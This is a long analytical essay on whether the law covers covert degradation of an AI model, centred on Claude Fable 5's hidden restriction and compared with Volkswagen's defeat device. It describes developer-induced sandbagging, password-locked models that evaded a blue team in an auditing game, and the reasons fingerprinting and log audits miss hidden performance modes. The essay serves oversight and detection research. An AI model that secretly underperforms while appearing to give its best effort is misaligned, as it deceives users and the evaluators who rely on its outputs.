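No regulator had approved Claude Fable 5's performance, but consumer law still covered its first customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule in the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Section 5 requires a company not to mislead people about what they are getting, so the lack of a legal minimum for an AI model's helpfulness, which weakens the defeat-device analogy, matters much less here. Disclosure matters more, because a company that tells customers clearly about a limit has usually not deceived them, whereas telling EPA about a defeat device does not make it lawful.

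### Two separate tests

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company deceives consumers if something it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person in the customer's position. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to find a customer who was fooled, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes. It also does not have to prove that the company meant to fool anyone.

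The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance or safety, are material. To show that an advertisement implies a claim, the FTC needs outside evidence of how consumers understood it, such as a survey, unless the meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, don't count. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, classifies the AI slogan "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery.

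Unfairness is a different test, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim about its product. International Harvester, for example, sold tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the tank, and for years did not warn owners properly. The FTC decided in 1984 that this failure to warn was unfair but not deceptive.

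A developer accused of unfairness can argue that a restriction made for safety reasons did more good than harm. That argument is no defense to a charge of deception, because the deception test does not weigh costs and benefits. A misleading claim is unlawful even if the company had an excellent reason for making it.

### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

The FTC used both tests against Volkswagen's American subsidiary in March 2016. Since late 2008 the company had sold or leased more than 550,000 diesels, at an average price of about $28,000, and had advertised them as "clean diesel". It also claimed in promotional material that the cars reduced NOx by 90 percent. The FTC alleged that Volkswagen's claims about low emissions and legal compliance were false. This was an ordinary deception case, and the FTC could have brought it even if the cars had been dirty for some reason other than a defeat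 device.

The FTC also accused Volkswagen of giving its dealers the means to deceive customers. A company can be liable for supplying misleading sales material, even if the people who pass it on believe it. Many businesses build products on an AI developer's model and advertise what those products can do. If the developer has secretly weakened the model for some of that work, these businesses may be making false claims without knowing it.

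The FTC's remaining claim alleged that selling cars with the device was an unfair practice in itself, regardless of how the cars were advertised. Buyers had paid for cars that were worth less than they thought, they could not have discovered the hidden software, and a device for beating a test gave them no benefit that outweighed the loss.

Volkswagen settled, so no judge ruled on any of this. Its agreement with the FTC provided up to about $10 billion for owners of the 2.0-litre cars. The FTC would struggle to get that money today, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the agency had relied on for refunds does not allow them. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, but it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An AI developer that removed a hidden restriction after two days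 might face little more than an order not to do it again.

### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's reversal, the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems that pursue aims their users don't know about. The FTC was responding to a December 2025 order from President Trump, not to Anthropic's restriction. The order told it to address state laws that, in his administration's view, make companies alter truthful AI output, and the proposal cites Colorado's AI law as an example. Both commissioners voted for the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

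The FTC argues that AI companies' marketing has told consumers, expressly or by implication, that an AI product tries to give "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers rely on this, and by one developer's figures, they accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. On this reasoning, a company probably deceives consumers if it secretly steers answers "toward objectives other than those that consumers ask for or expect" (quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*).

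The FTC's examples are political, such as a model trained to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question, but its wording is much broader. A developer that deliberately gives a worse answer about training infrastructure is also steering the output away from what the user asked for. That contradicts "the best output possible" more directly than a contested answer about history does.

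The FTC accepts that AI systems balance several aims, such as accuracy and brevity, and that users often expect this. It also treats a company's motive as irrelevant, whether it is profit, public pressure or obedience to a state law. Anthropic's worry about speeding up less careful developers would presumably be no defence either.

According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), wrong answers that result from real technical limits do not break the law by themselves, though a company may still deceive people by understating how often its system makes mistakes. The phrase "resource constraints" leaves room for dispute. A developer that cuts the computation behind each answer to save money could say that it still gives the best answer its budget allows, but the user, who cannot see the budget, might disagree.

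The FTC also does not object to a company blocking illegal content or cyberattacks, reasoning that consumers would not expect an AI system to produce material that the First Amendment clearly does not protect. That reasoning fits a refusal to write malware well. It is hard to apply to Fable 5's original restriction, because designing a training pipeline is lawful and a user who expects a refusal does not necessarily expect a bad answer that looks like a good one.

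A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other aims, but the FTC requires the notice to be prominent and clear enough to change what a consumer would otherwise believe. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and a notice that appears once and then moves to the fine print probably isn't either. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), an advertising law firm, explains that the more a practice departs from what people expect, the more visible and persistent the notice has to be. A prominent false claim is also still false even if a correction follows in small type.

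The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) recorded that the comment period closed on July 31 and listed the proposal as still in consultation. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC reads existing law, and judges would decide whether that reading was right.

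### Objections to the proposal

Groups that rarely agree with one another opposed the proposal, and their most serious concern was free speech. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) compares the proposal to a policy under which a federal agency would announce that newspapers promise to report the truth, then require any paper with a hidden ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. The three groups argue that developers make editorial choices at every stage of training, so there is no neutral model that the FTC could tell them to restore.

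Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, cite a precedent from 2004, when activists asked the FTC to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced". The chairman declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka, Jung and Boulton also argue that motive matters, because the Supreme Court treats an economic motive as one factor that makes speech commercial and, in their view, the FTC has no power over noncommercial speech.

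Critics also think the FTC is exceeding its authority. Its earlier AI cases concerned claims about products, for instance that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. Public Knowledge and its co-signers say that the normal remedy for a false claim is to stop making it, whereas the proposal would require the company to redesign its model or publish a disclaimer that satisfies the FTC. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) wants the whole statement withdrawn for lack of legal support and accuses the FTC of serving a political agenda.

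Civil rights groups object to the attack on state laws. The ACLU (2026) points out that the FTC has no evidence that people expect AI systems to ignore anti-discrimination law, and that consumers may well expect the opposite. It adds that rejecting a job applicant is conduct, which states can regulate, even when software makes the decision. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The National Consumer Law Center says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC is wrong to assume that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

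The proposal is also vague. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line between bias and ordinary design "may be difficult to draw". A company that can't tell where the line is will probably stay far away from it, and a later administration could draw it somewhere else. Public Knowledge and its co-signers mention climate science and vaccine safety as subjects on which a future FTC might demand changes.

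The proposal has some support. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank FDD, starts from a similar premise, that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, agrees with the FTC about motive, fine print and honest errors. But he thinks the FTC has assumed that companies made a promise, when it should have to prove this for each company.

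Sayyed's other complaint, which is awkward for developers who care about safety, is that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from her goal just as an undisclosed political aim does. He concludes that the FTC should require disclosure of both or of neither, unless it can show that consumers expect one and not the other. This seems right. A developer can reasonably ask the law to let it restrict dangerous help, but it needs a further reason to hide the restriction.

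Most of these objections are much weaker against hidden degradation. An official needs a view about history to decide whether an answer about history is biased, but needs only a developer's records to decide whether the developer ran software that made its answers worse. Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to checkable facts, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. A claim about which model is answering at full strength can also be checked.

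Public Knowledge and its co-signers also accept that the government may be able to require some factual disclosures, including a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives it. In a study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. But publishing the prompt would expose only some hidden restrictions, because Anthropic's list of methods included steering vectors and fine-tuning, which would not appear there.

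### A paragraph in a 319-page system card

The FTC's strongest evidence would be the launch post, which left out the restriction described in section 1.5 of the system card. In the post, Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Unlike a slogan, that claim can be tested, and it was probably false for the secretly restricted sessions. The FTC would also presume that the claim was material because it concerns performance. The promise to tell users about fallbacks made the omission more misleading, because users who expect to be told about a downgrade will assume there wasn't one if they hear nothing.

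Anthropic's best answer is that it disclosed the restriction to the engineers it was meant to affect. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Engineers who build frontier models are much more likely to read a system card than phone buyers are to read a software licence, and critics found the paragraph about the restriction within hours. But Anthropic addressed the launch post to everyone, and the classifier could also flag a student or a hospital researcher by mistake. Section 1.5 of the card was fine print for those people, because they had little reason to open the card.

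It is harder to say whether Anthropic deceived an engineer who had read section 1.5. She knew that Anthropic weakened some answers but not whether it had weakened hers, so one could call her uncertain rather than misled. The FTC might reply that each weakened answer was itself a misleading practice, because it looked like the model's real attempt. No court seems to have considered this argument for an AI model, and a court could decide it either way.

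A court might also accept Anthropic's general claim about performance as close enough, because it was true for 99.97 percent of traffic.

The FTC could avoid the argument about what people understood by calling the restriction unfair. It would then have to show a substantial injury, which can be made up of small losses to many people. In the earlier hypothetical, the classifier wrongly weakened the answers to 2,100 of every 10 million requests. If each bad answer wasted two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, the loss would be $420,000 per 10 million requests. The engineers could hardly have avoided that loss, because Anthropic had designed the restriction so that they would not notice it.

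Anthropic would argue safety here, and the FTC would have to weigh that argument. A visible fallback offers much of the same protection, and Anthropic switched to one within two days, which weakens its argument. However, the visible classifier catches more harmless requests, which is a real drawback of the open approach. The result is hard to predict without knowing how much worse the hidden answers were.

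The deception claim is good for customers who relied on the launch post and never saw the card, but doubtful for customers who had read the card. The FTC might still have declined to pursue the case, since Anthropic quickly withdrew the restriction and apologised.

### Notice at the time of use

If a notice tells a user that Opus 4.8 answered her question because Fable 5 would not, there is little left to mislead her about. Such a notice also avoids most of the free speech problem, because it states a plain fact and does not make the company describe its values in the government's words.

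The notice has to be specific. The user would learn nothing useful from a message that Anthropic had "optimised" the response, and it might mislead her further.

Notice given when a limit applies also comes after the customer has paid. Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a seller who attracts a buyer with a misleading claim may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. If a developer advertised its best model without mentioning limits, then sent half of a subscriber's requests to a weaker one, the advertisement could be deceptive even if the developer told her each time. The safest course is to describe the limits before the sale and give notice when they apply. Fable 5.2's trained limits are a partial exception, since there is no particular moment to give notice of them. Anthropic disclosed them in the launch post, where a buyer would look.

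Users sometimes reach a developer's model through another company's software. When Anthropic blocks a request, it may notify that software, which may then send the request to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic has then notified its own customer, the software company, but that company may have deceived the user by hiding the switch.

### Business customers and contracts

The people most affected by Fable 5's restriction were probably professionals, and it isn't obvious that a rule about consumers protects them. The FTC has long brought cases on behalf of small businesses, and a federal court in Illinois accepted in 2008 that a business can be a consumer under the Act. A large AI laboratory would be a less sympathetic victim because it has lawyers to negotiate its contract and engineers to test what it buys. However, testing is of limited use against a restriction the laboratory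 doesn't know to look for.

A contract can change what a business may reasonably expect. The developer might reserve the right to alter the service, promise no particular level of performance or, as Anthropic did, forbid customers to build competing models. A customer who breaks such a ban has a weak complaint about losing access. But customers cannot tell from the ban that the developer will enforce it with bad answers, and a developer that discovers a breach can close the account instead. The contract also does not bind the FTC, which is not a party to it.

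Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act. They would have to rely on state consumer law, breach of contract or fraud. Fraud generally requires proof that the company knew its statement was misleading. Another federal law, the Lanham Act, lets companies sue over false advertising, but the Supreme Court explained in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that it does not protect a business whose supplier misled it into buying an inferior product. An AI laboratory complaining about Claude's answers would be in that position. To sue under the Lanham Act, it would need to show that Anthropic's advertising had cost it sales or damaged its reputation.

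### The European rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions, which include leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Unclear or late information can also count as an omission under the same rule, which France applied to Apple. Disclosing a restriction only in a long technical document would risk breaking the directive, for much the same reasons as in the United States.

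Directive 2019/770, on digital content and services, goes further because it gives consumers rights over the quality of the service. An AI subscription must perform as well as people can reasonably expect of a service of its type, taking into account the developer's public statements. A developer can supply something worse in a particular respect only if it tells the consumer specifically about the shortfall and the consumer expressly and separately accepts it when making the contract. A paragraph in a system card plainly does not meet that standard, and a prominent launch post might not either, because consumers don't have to accept it.

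The Directive also covers changes during a subscription. Unless a change is needed to keep the service up to standard, the contract must allow it and give a valid reason, and the developer must tell the consumer about it clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the developer normally has to give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer has 30 days to cancel free of charge. Anthropic lowered the default effort for Claude Code and explained the change only after reversing it. These rules seem to address that kind of change, though Anthropic could reply that the lower default had little effect on the service because users could change it themselves.

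These rights belong to people acting outside their trade or profession, unless a member state extends them. Many programmers and most AI researchers would therefore not be covered. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is covered, often even on a free plan, because the Directive also applies when consumers supply personal data instead of money. If a fault appears during a continuous subscription, the developer generally has to prove that the service met the standard, but the consumer first has to notice that something is wrong.

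## How can a hidden performance mode be found?

Consumer law helps customers who know something is wrong, but a developer that hides a performance mode gives them no sign that it exists. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's software by driving the cars outside the official test and comparing their emissions with a legal limit. AI testers can also try a model on any task they like, but no law sets a minimum quality for its answers, and testers often have no other standard to compare them with.

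### Road tests in California

The ICCT hired West Virginia University's emissions centre, CAFEE, to test three diesel cars on American roads. A later CAFEE presentation (2019) identifies the cars as a VW Jetta, a VW Passat and a BMW X5, and gives the project award as about $69,000.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted each car with a portable system that analyses exhaust during driving. They used five routes in California: a highway into Los Angeles, a hilly rural road near Mount Baldy, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

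| Car | NOx on the five routes, compared with the limit | NOx in California's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| VW Passat | 5 to 20 times | A little over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below it, except about 10 times on the hilly route | Not tested |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory, so a fault in the cars could not explain the road results. The team had also found no fault codes, and it drove with warm engines, which normally emit less NOx than cold ones.

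Even so, the Passat could have passed a badly chosen road test. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on the long drive, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating, and warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Regulators confronted the company with the findings in May 2014 (Daly and Krisher, 2015, *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*). The road tests established the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but Volkswagen explained it only when the company risked losing approval for its next diesels.

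### Reading the engine software

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) later worked out how the software recognised a test. They collected firmware images (copies of the software in an engine computer) from car-tuning enthusiasts and a Volkswagen website for repair shops. On tuning websites, they also found technical documents by Bosch, which made the engine computers.

The documents described a function called the "acoustic condition". For each moment after the engine starts, the software stores the minimum and maximum distance the car should have covered. A car that stays between the two is probably following an official test cycle.

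Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware for such pairs of curves and compares them with the published test cycles. It analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, in less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active. Finding the code does not prove that it made the exhaust dirtier, so they also checked whether the function influenced the settings of one emission control, exhaust recirculation, and confirmed that it did in 247 images.

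The program finds only devices built like Volkswagen's. Contag and colleagues also found a timer-based defeat device in the Fiat 500X, but they did so by hand, and their program would not have recognised it. Software analysis works well once somebody knows what to search for, whereas the road tests could reveal a problem before anyone knew how the software worked.

### Extra tests that manufacturers can't rehearse

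A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) told manufacturers in a letter to expect additional tests under normal driving conditions. The letter did not list the driving cycles, so engineers could not tune a car for them. EPA also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production vehicles for testing on request.

The Code of Federal Regulations already allowed EPA to run such tests, but the agency had used its road-testing equipment on heavy trucks, which pollute more in total. An EPA official told Daly and Krisher that the agency had the technology but had to choose where to deploy its resources.

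The EU made a road test part of type approval in 2017. The guide *EU: Light-duty: Real-Driving Emissions (RDE)* explains that a valid trip lasts between 90 and 120 minutes, with portable equipment on board. These rules are public, so manufacturers can still prepare for the test to some extent. Testing vehicles after approval helps. According to the European Court of Auditors, member states must now test vehicles in circulation, and the European Commission can also test them, withdraw approvals and impose penalties.

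### Does a service supply the model it advertises?

The closest AI equivalent of a road test is to send a model ordinary requests and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Most research on this method concerns resellers, which can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely, covering 24 connections to named models. To check whether each connection led to the model it named, they used fingerprinting, which relies on prompts that different models tend to answer in characteristic ways. Eleven of the 24 connections failed the check, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5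 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

A failed check does not prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fingerprint can support a suspicion about which model is answering, but cannot confirm it or show what the operator intended. They did not contact the resellers during the audit, because a warning might have changed the service being measured.

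Telling two versions of the same model apart is much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models with compressed versions that store the same numbers less precisely and are cheaper to run. Programs trained to recognise each version's writing were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks did little better. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent and its compressed version scored 77.8 percent.

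A statistical comparison of many answers had some success with larger models. But when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test detected the difference about as often as it would produce a false positive.

Cai and colleagues got the strongest software evidence from log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. The tester needs a provider that publishes these numbers and a copy of the genuine model for comparison. In March 2025 Anthropic did not publish them, and nobody outside the company could run their own copy of its models.

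The newest method is cheap and works better, at least for detecting when one model has been replaced with another. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, asked models to choose from short lists of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models consistently favour certain options, even when told to choose at random. The auditor asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted source.

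Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genuine model picks blue over red in 600 of 1,000 answers, while the suspect service picks blue in 20 of 50. If both used the same model, a gap this large would occur about once in 200 tries, so p = 0.005. The audit combines the p-values for all five questions:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) ÷ π

If the other four questions give p = 0.5, which is no evidence either way, T is about 12.7 and the combined p is about 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The service therefore fails because of a single revealing question, whose result would have been hidden by a plain average of the five p-values.

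Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. This accuracy figure makes the audit look slightly better than it is because, for each model, it averages 15 dishonest cases with one honest one. The audit could wrongly accuse one in 20 honest services and still be 99.7 percent accurate by this measure.

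The audit also sometimes raised an alarm when only the model's settings or hidden instructions had changed. Such an alarm helps someone looking for any undisclosed change, but it cannot show whether the answers got worse.

### Why these audits would have missed Fable 5's restriction

A reseller audit compares the reseller's model with the developer's own service, which it treats as the trusted source. If the developer is the suspect, a match shows only that the reseller passes on the same restricted model.

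The questions would also have been unsuitable, because a request to choose a colour would not have triggered Fable 5's classifier. If 0.03 percent of requests were affected, as Anthropic estimated, even 250 requests drawn at random from all of Fable 5's traffic would have had only a 7 percent chance of including at least one affected request.

A tester can save a model's answers at launch, repeat the questions each week, and use the same statistics to compare the new answers with the saved ones. This might catch a change like the lower default effort in Claude Code. It could not have revealed the original restriction in Fable 5, because that was already in place at launch.

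Ferrara proposes a more targeted search that needs only public access. The tester keeps the task the same and varies one possible trigger at a time, such as the prompt's format, who the user appears to be, or signs that somebody is monitoring the model. A large change for one trigger and none for the others suggests a hidden switch. Ferrara has not yet validated the method, and it finds only the kinds of trigger that the tester thinks to vary. It also works poorly for Fable 5, where the task itself was the trigger. If a tester replaces a question about training pipelines with one about web design, the answers may differ because one subject is harder.

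### Inspecting the model itself

The UK AI Security Institute found that testers can be badly wrong about a model even when they have access to its weights, the apparent equivalent of an engine's firmware. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. In this kind of sandbagging, the developer causes the underperformance rather than the model deciding to hold back. The password let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three models were honest, but two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could look suspicious.

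The blue team had to identify which of the five models were sandbagging. It had the weights, could read and change every instruction, and could compare the models with a weaker one it knew was honest. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident about releasing only one model, which was a sandbagger.

In a second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It got two of the five right, still slightly worse than guessing. Its best method was to train a model on a single correct example of a test question. This sharply raised one sandbagger's scores, which allowed the team to identify it. Later analysis showed that the training restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it for removing possible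 sandbagging before an evaluation, but are more cautious about using it to judge whether a model is sandbagging.

The blue team also tried probes, which check a model's internal calculations for signs of deception. The probes gave better evidence than reading the answers, but they also reacted to odd behavior in the honest models, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

One blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate for real audits. The red team was also trying hard to avoid detection, so an accidental fault might be easier to spot. But a company that deliberately weakened its model for an official test would try to hide it too.

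Even a perfect inspection of Fable 5's original weights might have found nothing, because Anthropic's listed methods included altered prompts and steering vectors, which software adds from outside the weights. An inspector would have needed the classifier and the software that handles requests. The request-handling software is more like engine firmware than the weights are, because programmers write it in code that other programmers can read.

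### Did the model fail, or did the developer block it?

Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, objected that evaluators of Fable 5 could not tell whether the model had failed at a task or Anthropic had blocked it. This makes a test score hard to interpret even for someone who has read about the restriction.

The following numbers are hypothetical. An unrestricted model solves 60 percent of the tasks in a test. A hidden restriction affects 30 percent of the tasks and halves the success rate on them, from 60 to 30 percent. The measured score is:

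0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 30% = 51%

The evaluator sees only the 51 percent. The score would be the same if the restriction blocked 15 percent of the tasks, since 0.85 × 60 is also 51, or if there were no restriction and the model could solve only 51 percent. Running more tasks would make the score more precise, but the evaluator still could not tell which explanation was right.

Whether 51 percent is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer whose work had the same mix of tasks as the test would get 51 percent. A customer who never worked on the restricted subject would get 60 percent, and one who worked only on that subject would get 30 percent. Someone judging the danger from stolen weights would also need the 60 percent figure.

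If the developer marks each restricted answer, the evaluator can exclude those tasks and recover the 60 percent from the rest, provided the tasks are equally hard. Outside testers could do this for Fable 5's visible fallbacks, but not for the hidden restriction.

### What access would help

An AI model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, although the developer has changed nothing. Cai and colleagues found that even with random word choice switched off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the text that the researchers' own copies of the models wrote in response to 100 prompts. Testers can deal with much of this variation by repeating each question many times, which requires generous usage limits. It also helps if they can fix the model's settings and see its log probabilities.

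Repeating tests takes time, however, and the developer may change the product before the tester has finished. Investigators can keep a car that still runs the old software, but an AI developer can replace a model, its hidden instructions or a classifier every week, and testers then lose access to the old version. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes an audit may behave differently later. Testers would need a record of every change and access to dated versions that the developer preserves unchanged, including the surrounding software.

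Volkswagen's software had to infer from speed and steering that a car was being tested, whereas an AI developer can look at the name on the account. The developer may have good reasons to treat testers differently, such as lifting a safeguard for approved research, but testers then learn little about what customers get. Testers could avoid this by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot connect with them. The developer would have to permit this in its terms, and some testing for dangerous abilities would still need special permission.

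The most serious obstacle is the lack of a reference copy. With an unrestricted model for comparison, a tester could investigate the earlier hypothetical fairly easily. The tester would need to run about 480 tasks on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall from 60 to 51 percent at the usual significance threshold. A tester who suspected the right subject, where success fell from 60 to 30 percent, would need only about 40 on each. The developer could provide the unrestricted model under supervision, without handing over the weights. Anthropic's partners with access to Mythos 5 might have been able to make this comparison in June, but only if Anthropic had not restricted Mythos 5 in the same way.

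The developer's request logs would be even more direct evidence. An inspector could use them to see which requests the classifier had flagged and what the software did next, and then rerun a sample of requests with the restriction off. The logs also contain customers' private work, so the inspector might have to examine them on the developer's premises or see only selected fields.

A dishonest developer could hand over incomplete logs or the wrong reference model. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced total output by less than 3 percent. An inspector could use the certificate to check that customers get the version that testers examined. Somebody would still have to examine the certified software, because it could contain a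 hidden classifier.

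## What do AI safety rules already require?

Consumer law applies to AI companies much as it applies to phone manufacturers, but governments have also begun to write rules specifically for the most capable AI models. A developer would probably break the law in the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, if it weakened its model while testers checked whether it could help build a biological weapon, then sold the model at full strength. A developer that secretly gave users worse answers on certain subjects, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, could probably comply with all of these rules as long as it described the practice in its official reports.

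### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

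Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Because the article is short, the European Commission published a much longer Code of Practice that July. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, so a developer may comply with the Act in another way. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out.

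AI developers do not need a certificate to sell a model. But those that signed the Code send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they launch a model, or up to 15 business days later if the office thinks they are acting in good faith.

The Code's rules on testing directly address weakened models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that minimise "under-elicitation and model deception". Under-elicitation means getting less out of a model in a test than somebody could in practice. To avoid it, testers might give the model more computation, better tools or extra training.

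The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines deception as something a model does, such as underperforming when it detects an evaluation. This definition covers a model that sandbags by itself, but it fits less well when the developer causes the sandbagging. That developer still breaches the same rule by deliberately under-eliciting the model's capabilities, which is a worse breach than forgetting to give the model a tool.

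The developer would also have trouble writing an honest Model Report, which must describe every version on the market and how their safeguards differ, and compare the risk with the safeguards on to the risk from the "fully elicited" model. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are a weak check. If the developer had weakened the answers to a tenth of the tasks, five samples would include an affected answer only 41 percent of the time, and that answer might look like an ordinary failure.

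Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, or supplies misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false Model Report that nobody had formally requested could still breach the underlying duties, with the same maximum. A developer with €50 billion in annual turnover could owe €1.5 billion, which is in the same range as Cummins's penalty. The Commission has had this power only since August 2, 2026.

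After launch, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. The second version is close to the reference copy that outside testers of Fable 5 lacked, and comparing the two could expose a hidden restriction. But the access is for studying systemic risks, and a developer doesn't have to provide it if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The developer also chooses the evaluators under its own published criteria, so it knows who they are and could treat their accounts differently.

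### Why the Code probably allows hidden degradation

The Code's examples of safety measures include training a model to "refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses", but it doesn't distinguish openly unhelpful answers from those that appear to be the model's best effort. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Anthropic could therefore have presented Fable 5's original restriction as a legitimate safety measure, though a less obvious one than refusing to help with a weapon.

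Anthropic would have had to tell the AI Office, because the Model Report must describe all safety measures and their limitations. It would not have had to tell users, because the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even then, the developer may remove details that would make its safeguards less effective, an exception that could easily apply to a safeguard that depends on users not noticing it.

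The nearest equivalent for car manufacturers, the duty to report every auxiliary emission control device (AECD), is broader. The AI duty covers only safety measures, so a developer that reduces the computation behind each answer to save money may have nothing to list. The developer must update the Model Report before making a deliberate change that undermines its case that the model is safe enough, but making a model less capable will rarely undermine that case.

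Article 53 of the Act does more for customers by requiring developers to give businesses that build on their models enough information for a good understanding of the models' capabilities and limitations. A secret restriction on certain subjects is surely a limitation. However, a paragraph in a system card might satisfy this duty, and the duty doesn't cover people who only use a chatbot.

### California's SB 53

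California passed the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and the largest must include the results of their risk assessments and any role that outside evaluators played. A system card with this information meets the reporting requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

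The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. According to *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, the ban also covers large developers' statements about how they manage that risk and whether they follow their own frameworks. If a developer tested a deliberately weakened model and published the results as if they described the model on sale, its report would almost certainly be misleading.

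Lawmakers narrowed the ban before they passed it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This could protect a company whose model had sandbagged by itself without the company's knowledge, but it would not protect a company that had arranged the poor result. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that the maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is unlikely to deter a company with billions in revenue.

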